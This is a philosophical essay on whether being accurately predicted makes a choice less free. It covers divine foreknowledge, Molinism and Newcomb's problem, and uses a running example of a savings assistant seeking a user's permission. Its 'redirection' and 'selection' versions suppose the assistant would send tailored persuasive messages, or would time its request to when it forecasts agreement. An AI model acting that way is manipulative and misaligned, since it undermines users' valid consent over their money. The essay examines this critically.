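# Does being accurately predicted make a person's choice less free?

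## The question, the terms and one example in four versions

Philosophers have long asked whether a person acts less freely when someone knew in advance what they would do. The best-known versions concern God, and Boethius discussed one in the sixth century. But the same question arises for any good forecaster, whether a friend, an advertiser or a computer program, and it gets harder when the forecaster could also have changed the outcome.

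Suppose a software assistant asks a woman called Mara for permission to manage her savings, moving money between funds and trading on her behalf without checking with her each time. It explains the fees and risks correctly. Mara thinks about it for an evening. She dislikes managing her savings, has done it badly in the past and thinks the fees look reasonable, so she agrees. The four versions of this example differ only in the assistant's position.

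In the watched version, the system records what Mara reads and how long she takes, but makes no forecast. In the foreseen version, it uses her past choices to forecast, before asking her, that she will agree, and does nothing with the forecast. In the redirection version, it also forecasts a yes, but if it had forecast a no, it would have sent her messages built around her particular worries until she changed her mind. It never has to send them. In the selection version, the forecast determines whether and when the system asks Mara at all. It forecasts a no for Monday and a yes for Thursday, so it asks on Thursday. This report calls that practice selective solicitation.

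| Version | Did the system forecast her answer? | Could it have changed her mind? | Did the forecast affect what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | No | No | No |
| Foreseen | Yes | No | No |
| Redirection | Yes | Yes, but it never did | No |
| Selection | Yes | No | Yes, it settled when she got the question |

Mara cannot tell the four evenings apart, so if her yes is less free on one evening than on another, something she does not see makes the difference.

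### What "less free" can mean

Someone who objects to the assistant might mean that Mara is less responsible for her choice. "Free will" here means the control over one's choices that moral responsibility for them requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) also uses the term for a significant kind of control over one's actions. Being responsible, according to the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), means being a proper target for praise, blame, resentment and similar attitudes. So if the investments lose money, can Mara's husband fairly blame her for handing them over?

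The objector might instead have power in mind. Perhaps the system's owners can use it to steer Mara whenever they like. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call being exposed to such power "domination", whether or not anyone uses it.

Or the objection might be about permission. Dougherty (2019) explains in *Why does duress undermine consent?* that valid consent releases other people from duties they owe you. A hairdresser may cut your hair because you agreed, but if you agreed because the hairdresser threatened you with the scissors, the cut still wrongs you. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* has an example close to Mara's, in which a client authorises a broker to sell shares. The question for Mara is whether the assistant may now trade with her money.

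The word "autonomy" applies to more than one of these complaints. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, start from self-government and describe two families of theory. Psychological theories concern how a person's choices relate to their motives and values, while theories of personal autonomy also cover their social position and relations to other people. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, contrast autonomy with a life in which something other than oneself governs one's views and actions. It seems best to combine these ideas and define autonomy as governing one's choices by one's own reasons and values, without being governed by someone else. In the redirection version, Mara clearly decides by her own reasons, but it is much less clear whether the system also governs her.

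Problems with responsibility, power and consent often occur together, as they do in a kidnapping, but they can also occur separately. Suppose someone with severe kleptomania takes a scarf from a shop. If her disorder really compels her (and some researchers doubt that such disorders do), most people will blame her less, although nobody else has any power over her. The opposite combination is also possible. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that a man called Jones can be fully responsible for a choice even though another man, Black, stood ready to force him to make it.

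Whether consent is valid can depend on more than how voluntarily it was given. Dougherty imagines a club owner in serious financial trouble. In one case, a customer threatens to stay away, costing the club $1,000 in profit, unless she lets him into the VIP area. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. The owner gives in both times, under the same pressure and just as voluntarily, but her consent is valid only when the customer threatens a boycott. The difference has to come from what the customer was entitled to threaten, since her state of mind doesn't explain it.

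Consent can also fail when the person who receives it has done nothing wrong. In a case from Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, a bully tells a woman that he will beat her up unless she gives $500 to a third person, who takes the money in all innocence and puts it in his mattress. When she has escaped the bully and asks for it back, he ought to return it, because her agreement never made the money his. And consent can fail with no bully at all. On the usual standard in medicine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out, valid consent takes a person with the capacity to decide, who has enough information and agrees voluntarily. If Mara thought she was only letting the assistant look at her accounts, there is a good case that she has not authorised it to trade, even if nobody misled or pressed her. (If she had a clear explanation and ignored it, philosophers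 disagree.)

A shortage of options does not settle the matter either. A cancer patient may have only one tolerable course open to her, but *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* points out that no one would argue that this makes her consent to treatment invalid. When a man hands his wallet to a mugger, he could have refused in one sense, since his arm was under his control. In another sense he could not, since no reasonable person would have refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on alternative possibilities gives no clear answer to whether he could have refused, but the mugger clearly does not own the money.

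According to Kiener's *Coercion*, coercion invalidates consent and reduces blame. These effects rest on two judgements, that the coercer acted wrongly and that the victim has an excuse. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman, whose work Millum discusses, argues that neither judgement entails the other. If Berman is right, an argument that Mara is fully responsible for saying yes does not settle whether her yes authorises anything.

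### Determinism and the ability to do otherwise

Discussions of forecasts tend to turn into discussions of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses an example to show why this alarms people. Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on and he feels thirsty. Those causes look like his reasons for going, and they don't threaten his freedom. But determinism also has a much stranger consequence, that the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, already entailed Ted's trip. In Mara's case, too, the worry is about causes that were in place before she was born, not about the fees and the dislike of paperwork that helped cause her yes.

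Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Their classic argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) presents it, goes through alternatives:

1. If someone acts of their own free will, they could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, only one future is possible given the actual past and the laws, so no one can do otherwise than they do.
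3. Therefore, if determinism is true, no one acts of their own free will.

A different argument is about the source of an act rather than the alternatives to it. On this view, free will requires a person to be the ultimate source of what she does. Mara is not the ultimate source of her yes if conditions sufficient for it existed before she was born.

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Some of them used to say that Mara "could have refused" in the only sense that matters, because she would have refused had she wanted to. In one counterexample to that analysis, Danielle has a condition that makes her unable even to want to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted to, but she could not have wanted to, so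 it seems wrong to say that she was able to pick it up. Some compatibilists have since looked for a better account of ability, while others no longer think that free will requires alternatives.

That demand is the principle of alternative possibilities, the claim that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The principle is intuitive. Kurt deserves blame for stealing John's lunch, but blame seems out of place if someone brainwashed him into doing it. Opponents of the principle reply that Kurt may also have lost important moral or psychological capacities, and perhaps this loss excuses him. A fair test would need a case that removes only the alternatives, which Frankfurt's story about Jones and Black was meant to provide.

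Determinism does not distinguish the four versions of Mara's choice. If it is true, it is true in all of them, including the watched version, where nobody forecast anything. An incompatibilist would then have to call her unfree in all four, and a compatibilist would not think determinism made her unfree in any. So if a forecast makes her less free, it must do so by some means other than determinism.

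### Why predictable and determined are different things

Many people treat determinism and predictability as the same thing, partly because of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He illustrated determinism with an imagined intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and calculates the entire future from them. But the laws of nature could fix the future without anyone being able to calculate it. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state keep growing. If they double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinism reports a stronger result, that no intelligence inside a world remotely like ours could have the computing power to predict its actual future.

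A process can also be easy to forecast when nothing determines its outcome. Suppose nothing fixes Mara's answer in advance, but her reasons make the chance of a yes 98 percent. Someone who forecasts a yes in cases like hers will be right about 98 percent of the time, even though determinism is false. Similarly, on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can forecast very accurately what share of a large lump will decay within a year.

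An accurate prediction is a forecast, made before the choice, that does far better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. If 900 out of 1,000 customers agree to the assistant's request, a program that forecasts a yes for everyone is right 900 times without using any information about Mara. An accurate program might, for instance, get 990 right. That requires information about the individual customers, but it doesn't require determinism.

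### Always right and unable to be wrong

A forecaster who is always right is not necessarily infallible, because an infallible belief is one that could not have been false. Suppose a lecturer believes on good evidence that classes will begin on a certain date, and they do. She knew the date in advance, but she could have turned out to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) uses this example to explain why ordinary foreknowledge does not threaten freedom. In symbols, *B* stands for "the forecaster believes that Mara will agree" and *A* for "Mara agrees". A correct forecast requires only that *B* and *A* are both true, while an infallible one also requires □(*B* → *A*), where □ means "necessarily". This formula means that there is no possible situation in which the forecaster has the belief and Mara refuses.

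No track record, however long, can establish that a program is infallible, meaning that it could not make a mistake. A program that gets three forecasts in a thousand wrong on average still has about a one in twenty chance of getting 1,000 in a row right. Even a program that never made a mistake in its whole existence might have been able to make one.

Pendergraft's *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion* retells an example from the philosopher Nelson Pike. Smith believes that Jones (not the Jones in Frankfurt's example) will go to the beach on Saturday, and Jones goes. Jones could have stayed at home, and then Smith would have been wrong. He had the ability to do otherwise but didn't exercise it. If God holds the belief instead, and God cannot be mistaken, the ability looks "unexercisable", and it is hard to see how that differs from having no ability at all.

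In the foreseen version, Mara stands in the same relation to the system as Jones does to Smith. She could have refused, and its forecast would then have been wrong. An incompatibilist may object that determinism, if true, had already removed her ability to refuse, but the forecast would have played no part in that.

### What other cases change

The best-known cases of foreseen choice differ from Mara's, and from each other, in four features, including the certainty of the forecast. A God who cannot be mistaken predicts with complete certainty, while computer models and brain scans are less certain, with success rates that researchers can measure. Researchers have told ordinary people about Jill, a fictional woman whose choices a brain scanner predicts, and asked whether such prediction removes free will. In Martin Luther's case, the certainty came from his own convictions. He reportedly told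 the assembly at Worms in 1521 that he could do no other.

Other cases vary the power to intervene. Black can intervene in Jones's choice and relies on a forecast to know when to do so. The kindly master of republican political theory can interfere with his slave whenever he likes but happens never to want to, so he needs no forecast.

How the forecast is used is what matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory in which a predictor has already put money into boxes, or left it out, based on its prediction of the player's choice. It also matters for software that asks for permission only when it predicts the person will say yes, as in Mara's selection version.

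If a therapist foresees that a patient will kill someone but fails to act on the forecast, and the patient then kills that person, the patient may be fully responsible for the killing. The courts still have to decide what the therapist owed the victim.

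## A God who knows in advance what people will choose

A God who knows the whole future and cannot be mistaken about it would be a perfect predictor. Many religious people believe in such a God, and many of them also believe that people choose freely and deserve blame for their sins. Theological fatalism is the view that these beliefs conflict, because nobody can freely do what an infallible God already knew they would do.

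Pike (1965) argues in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action* that Boethius was right to see a conflict between God's foreknowledge and voluntary action, but did not identify all the assumptions behind it. Pike admits that this conclusion is counterintuitive, because it is odd that a description of what God knows could settle whether people act voluntarily.

### The argument from the fixed past

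Pike's example is a man called Jones who mows his lawn. With the assumptions separated, much as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates them, the argument is this:

1. Yesterday, God believed that Jones would mow his lawn today.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what happened yesterday.
3. So nobody can now do anything about the fact that God had this belief.
4. God cannot be mistaken. Necessarily, then, if God believed that Jones would mow, Jones mows.
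5. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, nobody can do anything about the other fact either.
6. So nobody can do anything about Jones's mowing, and Jones himself cannot refrain from it.
7. If Jones cannot refrain from mowing, he does not mow freely.
8. So Jones does not mow freely.

Step 4 alone would not show that Jones was unable to refrain from mowing. Necessarily, if Jones is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it doesn't follow that he was unable to marry. Similarly, God's infallibility guarantees that Jones mows if God believed he would, but it leaves open that Jones could have prevented both the belief and the mowing. Step 2 rules this out by holding that Jones can do nothing about the belief, and step 5 extends this to the mowing. In symbols, with F for "nobody can now do anything about the fact that", the fatalist reasons from F*B* and □(*B* → *A*)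 to F*A*. Philosophers have found counterexamples to some similar principles, but this one seems to have none, and few people reject it.

Pike made the same point by arguing that Jones could refrain only if he had the power to make God's belief false, to make it so that God never had the belief, or to make it so that the believer was not God. Pike thought that nobody could have any of these powers.

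The argument mainly troubles libertarians, who hold that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. If a compatibilist thinks Jones could refrain from mowing even if the laws of nature determined that he would mow, she will probably think he could also refrain if God knew he would mow. But a libertarian who believes in God's foreknowledge has to find a mistake in the argument.

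### Boethius and a God outside time

Boethius rejected step 1. He held that God is outside time and grasps the whole of history in a single timeless act, so God had no beliefs yesterday. Thomas Aquinas, who adopted this reply in the thirteenth century, compared God to the centre of a circle, which stands in the same relation to every point on the circumference. Strictly speaking, God sees Jones mowing the lawn rather than foreseeing it, and seeing him mow does not make him do it.

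Some critics object that a being outside time could hardly be a person. Linda Zagzebski, who is more sympathetic, points out that moving God's knowledge out of the past may not help Jones much. He can't change the past, and it is no clearer that he can affect a timeless realm. One can then rewrite steps 1 to 3 with "timelessly" in place of "yesterday". The new version is probably weaker, since people have firm intuitions that the past can't be changed but none about timelessness.

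Peter van Inwagen's objection is harder to avoid. A timeless God could still make things that exist in time, such as a stone slab with Jones's future choice carved into it. If the slab existed yesterday, and the God who had it carved cannot be wrong, the original argument works with the slab in place of the belief. The argument applies to any choice God has announced, though a Boethian might reply that God hardly ever announces choices, so most are unaffected. For Christians, the announced choices include the apostle Peter's denial of Jesus. Jesus told Peter that he would deny him three times before morning, and Christians usually blame Peter for doing so.

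### Past facts that depend on the future

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham rejected step 2 as a general rule. If a woman left Paris in May, nobody can now change the fact that she was there, which is a "hard" fact about the past. But whether that was her last visit depends on whether she ever goes back, so this is a "soft" fact, and she can still affect it. Ockham's followers hold that God's past beliefs about Jones are soft too, because they are partly about what Jones will do.

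Soft facts are surprisingly hard to identify. When Marilyn Adams revived Ockham's reply in 1967, she counted a fact about the past as soft if it entails something about the future. But the fact that Jack sat down yesterday entails that he will not sit down for the first time tomorrow. By her test that fact is soft, and so is every other fact about the past.

In 1986, Alvin Plantinga argued that Jones has the power to refrain from mowing, and that if he were to refrain, God would never have believed that he would mow. This is the second of Pike's three powers, and Plantinga thinks it is harmless. Jones does not change the past, since there is only one past, and he need not cause God's belief either. Instead, the past would have been different if he were not going to mow.

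But a belief someone held yesterday seems as hard a fact as an explosion last week. The woman's visit to Paris could have gone exactly as it did without being her last. John Martin Fischer argues that for God's belief to be soft in that way, the same state of God's mind would have to count as a belief that Jones will mow in the case where he mows, and as a different belief, or none, in the case where he doesn't. Few people would accept that about a mind unless they needed it to answer the fatalist.

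A newer version of the reply relies on the order of explanation. The early Christian writer Origen already held that God knows an event because it is going to happen, not the other way around. Trenton Merricks and others conclude that God's belief cannot limit Jones, since it depends on what he does. Patrick Todd answers with a case in which God punished Jones yesterday for what he will do tomorrow. The punishment depends on the act just as the belief does, but Jones has already suffered it, and it is hard to believe that he could still refrain. Defenders of the reply appeal to time travel stories, in which the past seems to depend on what people have yet to do. Both sides rely here mostly on their intuitions about the past.

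Origen seems right that God's knowledge does nothing to cause the mowing. David Hunt draws a different lesson from this and rejects step 7. He treats foreknowledge as a case like Frankfurt's Jones and Black, but without an intervener.

### Open theism

Open theists accept the argument's reasoning and conclude that God has no infallible foreknowledge of free choices. Like Boethius, they reject step 1, but for the opposite reason, because they think God is in time and does not know how the future will turn out. Swinburne's *In Defence of Open Theism* (2017) describes Pike's argument as an attempt to show that a God in time could not infallibly know a future event that nothing has determined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism* dates the wider debate to a 1994 book, *The Openness of God*, although several philosophers had defended the view earlier.

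Open theists disagree about why God doesn't know in advance what people will freely choose. Some think there is nothing to know, because "Jones will mow" is not true until he does it. This conflicts with how people ordinarily talk. If a neighbour said on Friday that Jones would mow on Saturday, and he did, most people would say the neighbour had been right. Others accept that the sentence was true on Friday but deny that anyone could have known it infallibly, because the evidence available before Jones decided left room for error.

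Many believers think open theism gives up too much religiously. In 2003 the Evangelical Theological Society considered expelling Clark Pinnock, who co-wrote the 1994 book *The Openness of God*. Open theists reply that a God who takes risks, and is sometimes disappointed, is closer to the God of the Bible.

Even so, the God of open theism would be an extremely good forecaster. Such a God knows everything about the present, including Jones's habits, his mood and the height of his grass, and so will usually be right about whether Jones is going to mow. But the forecast could be wrong, so it is the same kind of prediction as a machine's.

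### Running the argument on a machine

Suppose that at noon on Wednesday the assistant in Mara's example stores the forecast that she will agree, and it asks her that evening. The forecast is a pattern of charges in a memory chip, and nothing Mara does in the evening can change what the chip held at noon, so Step 2 clearly applies. The replies of Boethius and Ockham don't help, because the chip is in time and its state at noon is a hard fact.

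But step 4 is false because the program, unlike God, can be mistaken. Mara needs only the first of Pike's three powers to refuse, the power to make the forecaster wrong. It is absurd to suppose that anyone has this power over God, but customers often make sales forecasts wrong.

Making the program more accurate does not save the argument, because even a program with a perfect record would not be infallible. A program that is right 999 times in 1,000 does not take away 99.9 percent of Mara's ability to refuse. Almost everyone offered a free upgrade on a flight accepts it, though nearly all of them could turn it down. The predictor in Newcomb's problem does not take away the ability to choose otherwise either, as long as it is very accurate but not infallible.

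A program that could not be wrong would be different, because its stored forecast would have to guarantee Mara's answer, ruling out any hardware fault or change of heart. Determinism would not make a program infallible, since a program can miscalculate even in a deterministic world. Replacing God's belief with the state of the whole world at noon and the laws of nature only brings back the incompatibilist's argument from determinism, which does not depend on a forecast.

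A printout of the program's forecast might look exactly like van Inwagen's slab. But the slab threatens Jones's freedom only because its maker could not have been wrong, and nobody has reason to believe the program could not be wrong.

### Knowing what people would do

So far we have considered only God's knowledge of what Jones *will* do. Open theists point out that such knowledge seems to come too late to be of much use in governing the world. If God already knows that Jones will mow, God cannot use that knowledge to decide whether Jones mows, though Hunt argues that it could still be useful in other ways. To steer Jones, God needs to know what Jones *would* do in situations that may never arise.

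Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God knows, for every free creature that could exist, "exactly what that creature would freely do in any possible situation" (Adams 1991, *An Anti-Molinist Argument*). Molina called this "middle knowledge", and *Molinism and divine prophecy of free actions* places it between two other kinds. God's natural knowledge covers necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, which God does not control. God's free knowledge covers truths that could have been otherwise and that God does control, such as the fact that people exist. Middle knowledge covers truths that could have been otherwise but that God does not control.

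Molinists are libertarians, so they deny that anything determines what Jones does. Here is how God can nevertheless choose it for him:

1. Before creating anything, God knows that Jones would freely mow on a dry Saturday if his neighbour had just mowed. God also knows that if there were football on television, Jones would freely stay on the sofa.
2. God did not make either of these things true.
3. God wants Jones to mow.
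4. God creates Jones and the neighbour, arranges for the neighbour to mow on a dry Saturday and ensures that there is no football.
5. Jones mows, and nothing determined that he would.

If God had wanted Jones on the sofa, God would only have needed to arrange for a football match to be on. By choosing every person's situations in this way, God settles the whole of human history without causing any free choice. This also gives God foreknowledge, since anyone who knows what Jones would do in a situation, and knows that the situation will arise, knows what he will do.

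*Modest Molinism* (Bergmann 2024) compares the truths about what people would do to a hand of cards that God was dealt, except that nobody dealt it. These truths limit what God can bring about. If there is no situation in which Jones would freely mow at dawn, God cannot get him to do so freely. But God can ensure that every free choice anyone makes is one God has selected.

Middle knowledge does not obviously answer Pike. In *More on Molinism*, Fischer (2009) notes that Molinists think freedom is compatible with foreknowledge but not with determinism, and he has argued elsewhere that they assume the compatibility with foreknowledge without argument. Saying that God knows what Jones would freely do takes for granted that Jones can be free when God knows. Kvanvig is more generous in *Molinism*, a review of a collection of papers on the subject, and accepts a well-motivated theory as a response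 if it implies that the fatalist went wrong somewhere, even if it does not identify the false step. That seems fair, but someone who finds Pike's steps convincing will want to know which of them to give up.

### Is Jones under God's control?

Dean Zimmerman objects in *Yet Another Anti-Molinist Argument* (2009), which Bergmann sets out in detail, that Molina's God has too much control over people for them to be free. Zimmerman imagines specks of dust that existed before the Big Bang and could have formed endlessly many patterns. Molinists hold that truths about what people would freely do don't rest on any deeper facts. So it seems possible that Jones would mow if the specks had formed one pattern and stay indoors if they had formed another, with everything else about his Saturday the same. God could then control what Jones does on weekends by rearranging the dust.

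Zimmerman argues that if every consistent combination of such truths is possible, God might have faced one that made it possible to get any person to do anything open to them. Zimmerman thinks that people under such complete control would not be free, and that this is part of what "free" means, but concedes, "I do not see how to prove this."

Molinists have answered each part. William Lane Craig denies that Molinists must accept every combination as possible. Kvanvig agrees, but thinks Zimmerman can fairly ask which ones they do accept. Bergmann argues that God can steer people only through things that affect their mental states, which rules out the dust. But he concedes that this does not remove the worry about control, because God could use the neighbour's lawnmower instead.

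The main reply, which Bergmann takes from Thomas Flint, is that Zimmerman has given no argument that control of this kind takes away freedom. Jones could have stayed indoors that Saturday, and if he had, it would have been false that he would mow in those circumstances. So he has power over the truth that God relies on. Adams's argument challenges this reply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the truth about what Jones would do helps to explain why God created him, so it comes before his choice in the order of explanation. That truth is also inconsistent with his staying indoors, so something prior to his choice has already excluded the alternative, which should worry a libertarian.

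Bergmann also objects to the word "manipulation", because it suggests bad motives. Good parents steer their children to some extent, and even the God of open theism, who knows everyone's weaknesses, could steer people very effectively. This is a reasonable defence of God's character, but Zimmerman's complaint is about how much control God has, and good motives don't reduce that control.

Kvanvig traces the disagreement to what each side means by freedom. Zimmerman thinks that an action is not free if it is under someone else's control, whether or not that control is causal, while Craig asks whether the action is up to the person who does it. Craig's *Would've Could've Might've*, which addresses a different objection, requires only that nothing causally determine a choice for it to be free in the libertarian sense. If responsibility is the issue, Craig's test looks like the better one, at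 least for anyone whom Adams has not persuaded. But Jones is plainly subject to another's power, and would be even if everyone agreed that he deserved the credit for his lawn.

The two sides also discuss a story in Luke's gospel, in which Jesus sends his disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them to say "The Lord has need of it" if anyone asks why they are taking it. On the Molinist reading, Jesus knows that the owner will freely agree if he hears those words. Zimmerman and Bergmann both think the owner is free only if the people controlled by dust are free too, but Zimmerman concludes that none of them are free, while Bergmann concludes that they all are.

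Neither conclusion settles whether the disciples may take the donkey. By the ordinary standards for valid consent they may, because they asked openly and nobody threatened or deceived the owner. If something is wrong with his permission, the problem must be how Jesus chose the words. The same question arises for software that asks for permission only when it predicts that the user will agree, although its predictions can be wrong.

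## Newcomb's problem: choosing after a near-perfect predictor has acted

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor acts on its forecast before the person chooses. It changes only how much money the choice pays, whereas Molina's God arranges people's circumstances to get particular choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

A player has two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the second. Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the second box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both or to choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin. The predictor has been right about many earlier choices, both hers and other people's, and she knows all of this. Nothing she does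 now can change what is in the boxes.

| | The predictor expected one box, so the second box holds $1,000,000 | The predictor expected both, so the second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Many later versions, including the one in Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), make the first box transparent, so the player can see the $1,000 she would leave behind.

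### One box or both

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so the player's choice can't change what is in the second box. Taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so she is $1,000 better off either way. A friend who could see into the second box would want her to take both, whether or not the million was there.

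The argument for taking only the second box is that players who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while players who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. A player has no reason to think she is an exception.

Nozick went over both arguments again in 1974, as a guest in Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, after readers had sent in their solutions. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The other 22 writers suggested ways of cheating or thought the situation was impossible. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the online encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, more chose both boxes (39.0 percent) than one (31.2 percent).

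Nozick favoured taking both boxes, and explained why with a case about a gene. A man may have inherited a gene from his father that causes both a fatal disease in middle age and a leaning towards scholarship. He would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he chooses baseball because that would be a sign that he doesn't have the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about whether he has the gene, but it can't affect whether he has it. The same is true of the player's choice and the contents of the second box.

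Nozick also warned that a clear case can't simply settle a difficult one, because whatever makes it clearer might be a reason to decide the two differently. Many people who find the man's reasoning wild still take one box.

Decision theorists have turned the two arguments into general theories. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how well the person should expect things to go, given that she does it, so it recommends taking only one box. Causal decision theory ranks an act by what it would bring about, so it recommends taking both.

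One-boxers often object that two-boxers end up with less money. *Two-boxing is irrational* develops a related objection. Once a player expects to take both boxes, she also expects to get only $1,000, and the only aim she can give for her choice is to get more than she would have got by taking one. The paper argues that this aim couldn't justify anything. But people often seem to act on such aims. A farmer who knows that a storm has ruined most of her crop will still harvest the rest, because she would have even less if she didn't.

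### How accurate the predictor has to be

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly perfect for the two theories to disagree. Let R be the probability that it is right, and suppose this is the same for players who take one box and players who take both. The amounts a player should expect, given each choice, are:

- One box: R × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

One-boxers can expect more money than two-boxers when 2,000,000 × R is more than 1,001,000, where R is the predictor's accuracy. So evidential decision theory recommends taking one box when the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. At 90 percent, one-boxers can expect $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy, because whatever the predictor did, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one.

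The threshold is (L + S) / (2L), where S is the prize in the first box and L is the prize the second may hold. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) cut the larger prize to $10,000, reasoning that a million dollars might be a curse. This raises the threshold to 55 percent.

Nozick presumed that if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, everyone would take both boxes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one. The theories disagree even at 51 percent accuracy, and a predictor barely better than a coin toss doesn't make anyone less free. The dispute is therefore mostly about evidence and causes, and someone could settle it without deciding whether the player is free.

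### Is the player free?

Some of Gardner's readers thought the problem was self-contradictory. They said the player is supposed to choose, but if her decision is almost certainly predictable, she has no free will and can't really choose. Nozick replied that this objection is hard to maintain, because her choices seem to be exactly what the predictor forecasts.

The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a vote for free will, and would gladly give up the million. He admitted that the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this. But then he is as predictable as the people who take one box, and if being predictable makes them slaves, as he said, it should make him one too.

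Neal reports a more careful doubt from Mackie, who thought that asking what the player should do is "idle" if her existing character already determines her choice. Mackie softened this claim for cases where her character doesn't rigidly determine her choice, so the predictor can make mistakes.

Mackie's charge is only partly right. Even if the player's character determines what she will do, it may do so through her thinking, so that she takes both boxes because she followed the argument for taking both and found it convincing. If she had not thought about it, she might have chosen differently. Advice can help cause a choice even when the causes allow only one outcome, just as a doctor's advice can get a patient to stop smoking whether or not determinism is true. Determinism does threaten the idea that, with exactly the same past, the player could have rejected the advice, which is the incompatibilist's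 old worry.

The timing of the advice matters more. A good argument for one box may change both her choice and what is in the second box if she hears it before the predictor examines her, but after the forecast it can only affect whether she also takes the first box. Several of Gardner's correspondents said they would try hard to become one-boxers if the predictor was still gathering evidence. Some of them also hoped to change their minds at the last minute, but Nozick thought this underestimated the predictor.

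The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that the player in effect decided before the forecast, even if she had never heard of the problem, because thinking about it only reveals a view that was already latent in her. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach quite a different one. That seems right, because if her "latent view" is just whatever she would conclude after thinking the problem through, she still has to do that thinking.

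Richard Jeffrey, one of the founders of evidential decision theory, raised a similar doubt. He came to think that Newcomb problems are not decisions. He argued that the players have so much evidence linking their acts to the contents of the box that they can't see their deliberation as making a difference, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely. The philosopher James Joyce answered him in 2007 in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*

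Joyce replies that a person making up her mind creates new evidence about what she will do. Suppose the player learns that 95 percent of people like her take one box. Before she has thought about it, she should probably expect to do the same. But once she has decided to take both, her decision is much better evidence of what she will do than any statistic, so she doesn't have to treat the statistic as a fact about herself that her choice has to match.

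This account describes how things look to the player, and an incompatibilist can accept it and still deny that she is free. But it answers the complaint that a known forecast leaves her nothing to decide. Joyce later listed conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, which Neal discusses. They include a predictor who examines the player's brain and a player who is free to reconsider afterwards. Neal's own version also leaves the player free to reconsider, and he adds that he means "free" in the ordinary sense, which determinism need not rule out.

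### Can people predict their own choices?

Joyce's reply assumes that the player can have beliefs, while she is still deciding, about how likely she is to take each option. Isaac Levi and Spohn deny this. They hold that she can't assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between, or at least that such probabilities have no role in her decision.

One argument for this comes from betting. Decision theorists often measure a person's confidence by the price she would pay for a bet. Suppose someone offers the player a ticket that pays $50 if she takes both boxes. She can make the ticket win by taking both, so the price she is willing to pay mostly reflects what she intends to do, and the ticket gives her a new reason to take both. Levi also argued that if she were certain she wouldn't take both boxes, taking both would no longer be an option for her to deliberate about. He concluded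 that deliberation "crowds out" prediction.

Joyce and Alan Hájek think people can and do make such predictions. A bet may be a bad way to measure the player's confidence, but it doesn't follow that she has none. A large thermometer can warm a small cup of water, but the water still had a temperature before it was measured. A man who is trying to give up drinking may think it quite likely that he will go to a party while he is still weighing the reasons against it. He would be unwise to ignore this when he arranges for a friend to collect him. As for certainty, someone who is 90 percent sure of what she will do hasn't ruled out the alternatives.

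Joyce and Hájek seem to have the better case, though they can accept that these probabilities are odd. The player can change the probability she gives to taking one box by making up her mind, but she can't change her beliefs about the weather that way. The dispute matters to evidential decision theory because the usual definition of "the probability of the million, given that I take one box" divides by the probability that she takes one box. If she has no such probability, the theory needs another definition.

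It matters less to the question of freedom. Even if Levi and Spohn are right, the limit applies only to the person deliberating. She and other people can still predict one another. If Mara can't forecast her answer to the assistant while deliberating, that is because the answer is up to her.

### Predictors that rely on statistics

Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor would need only existing technology, a lot of money and a willingness to deceive people, although philosophers have often treated Newcomb's problem as science fiction. The predictor could group people by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and find out how often each group takes one box. Because people's answers to imaginary cases are unreliable, it would have to use false evidence of its accuracy to convince a large sample that they were playing the real game.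 It would repeat this until the accuracy it claimed matched the accuracy it could achieve.

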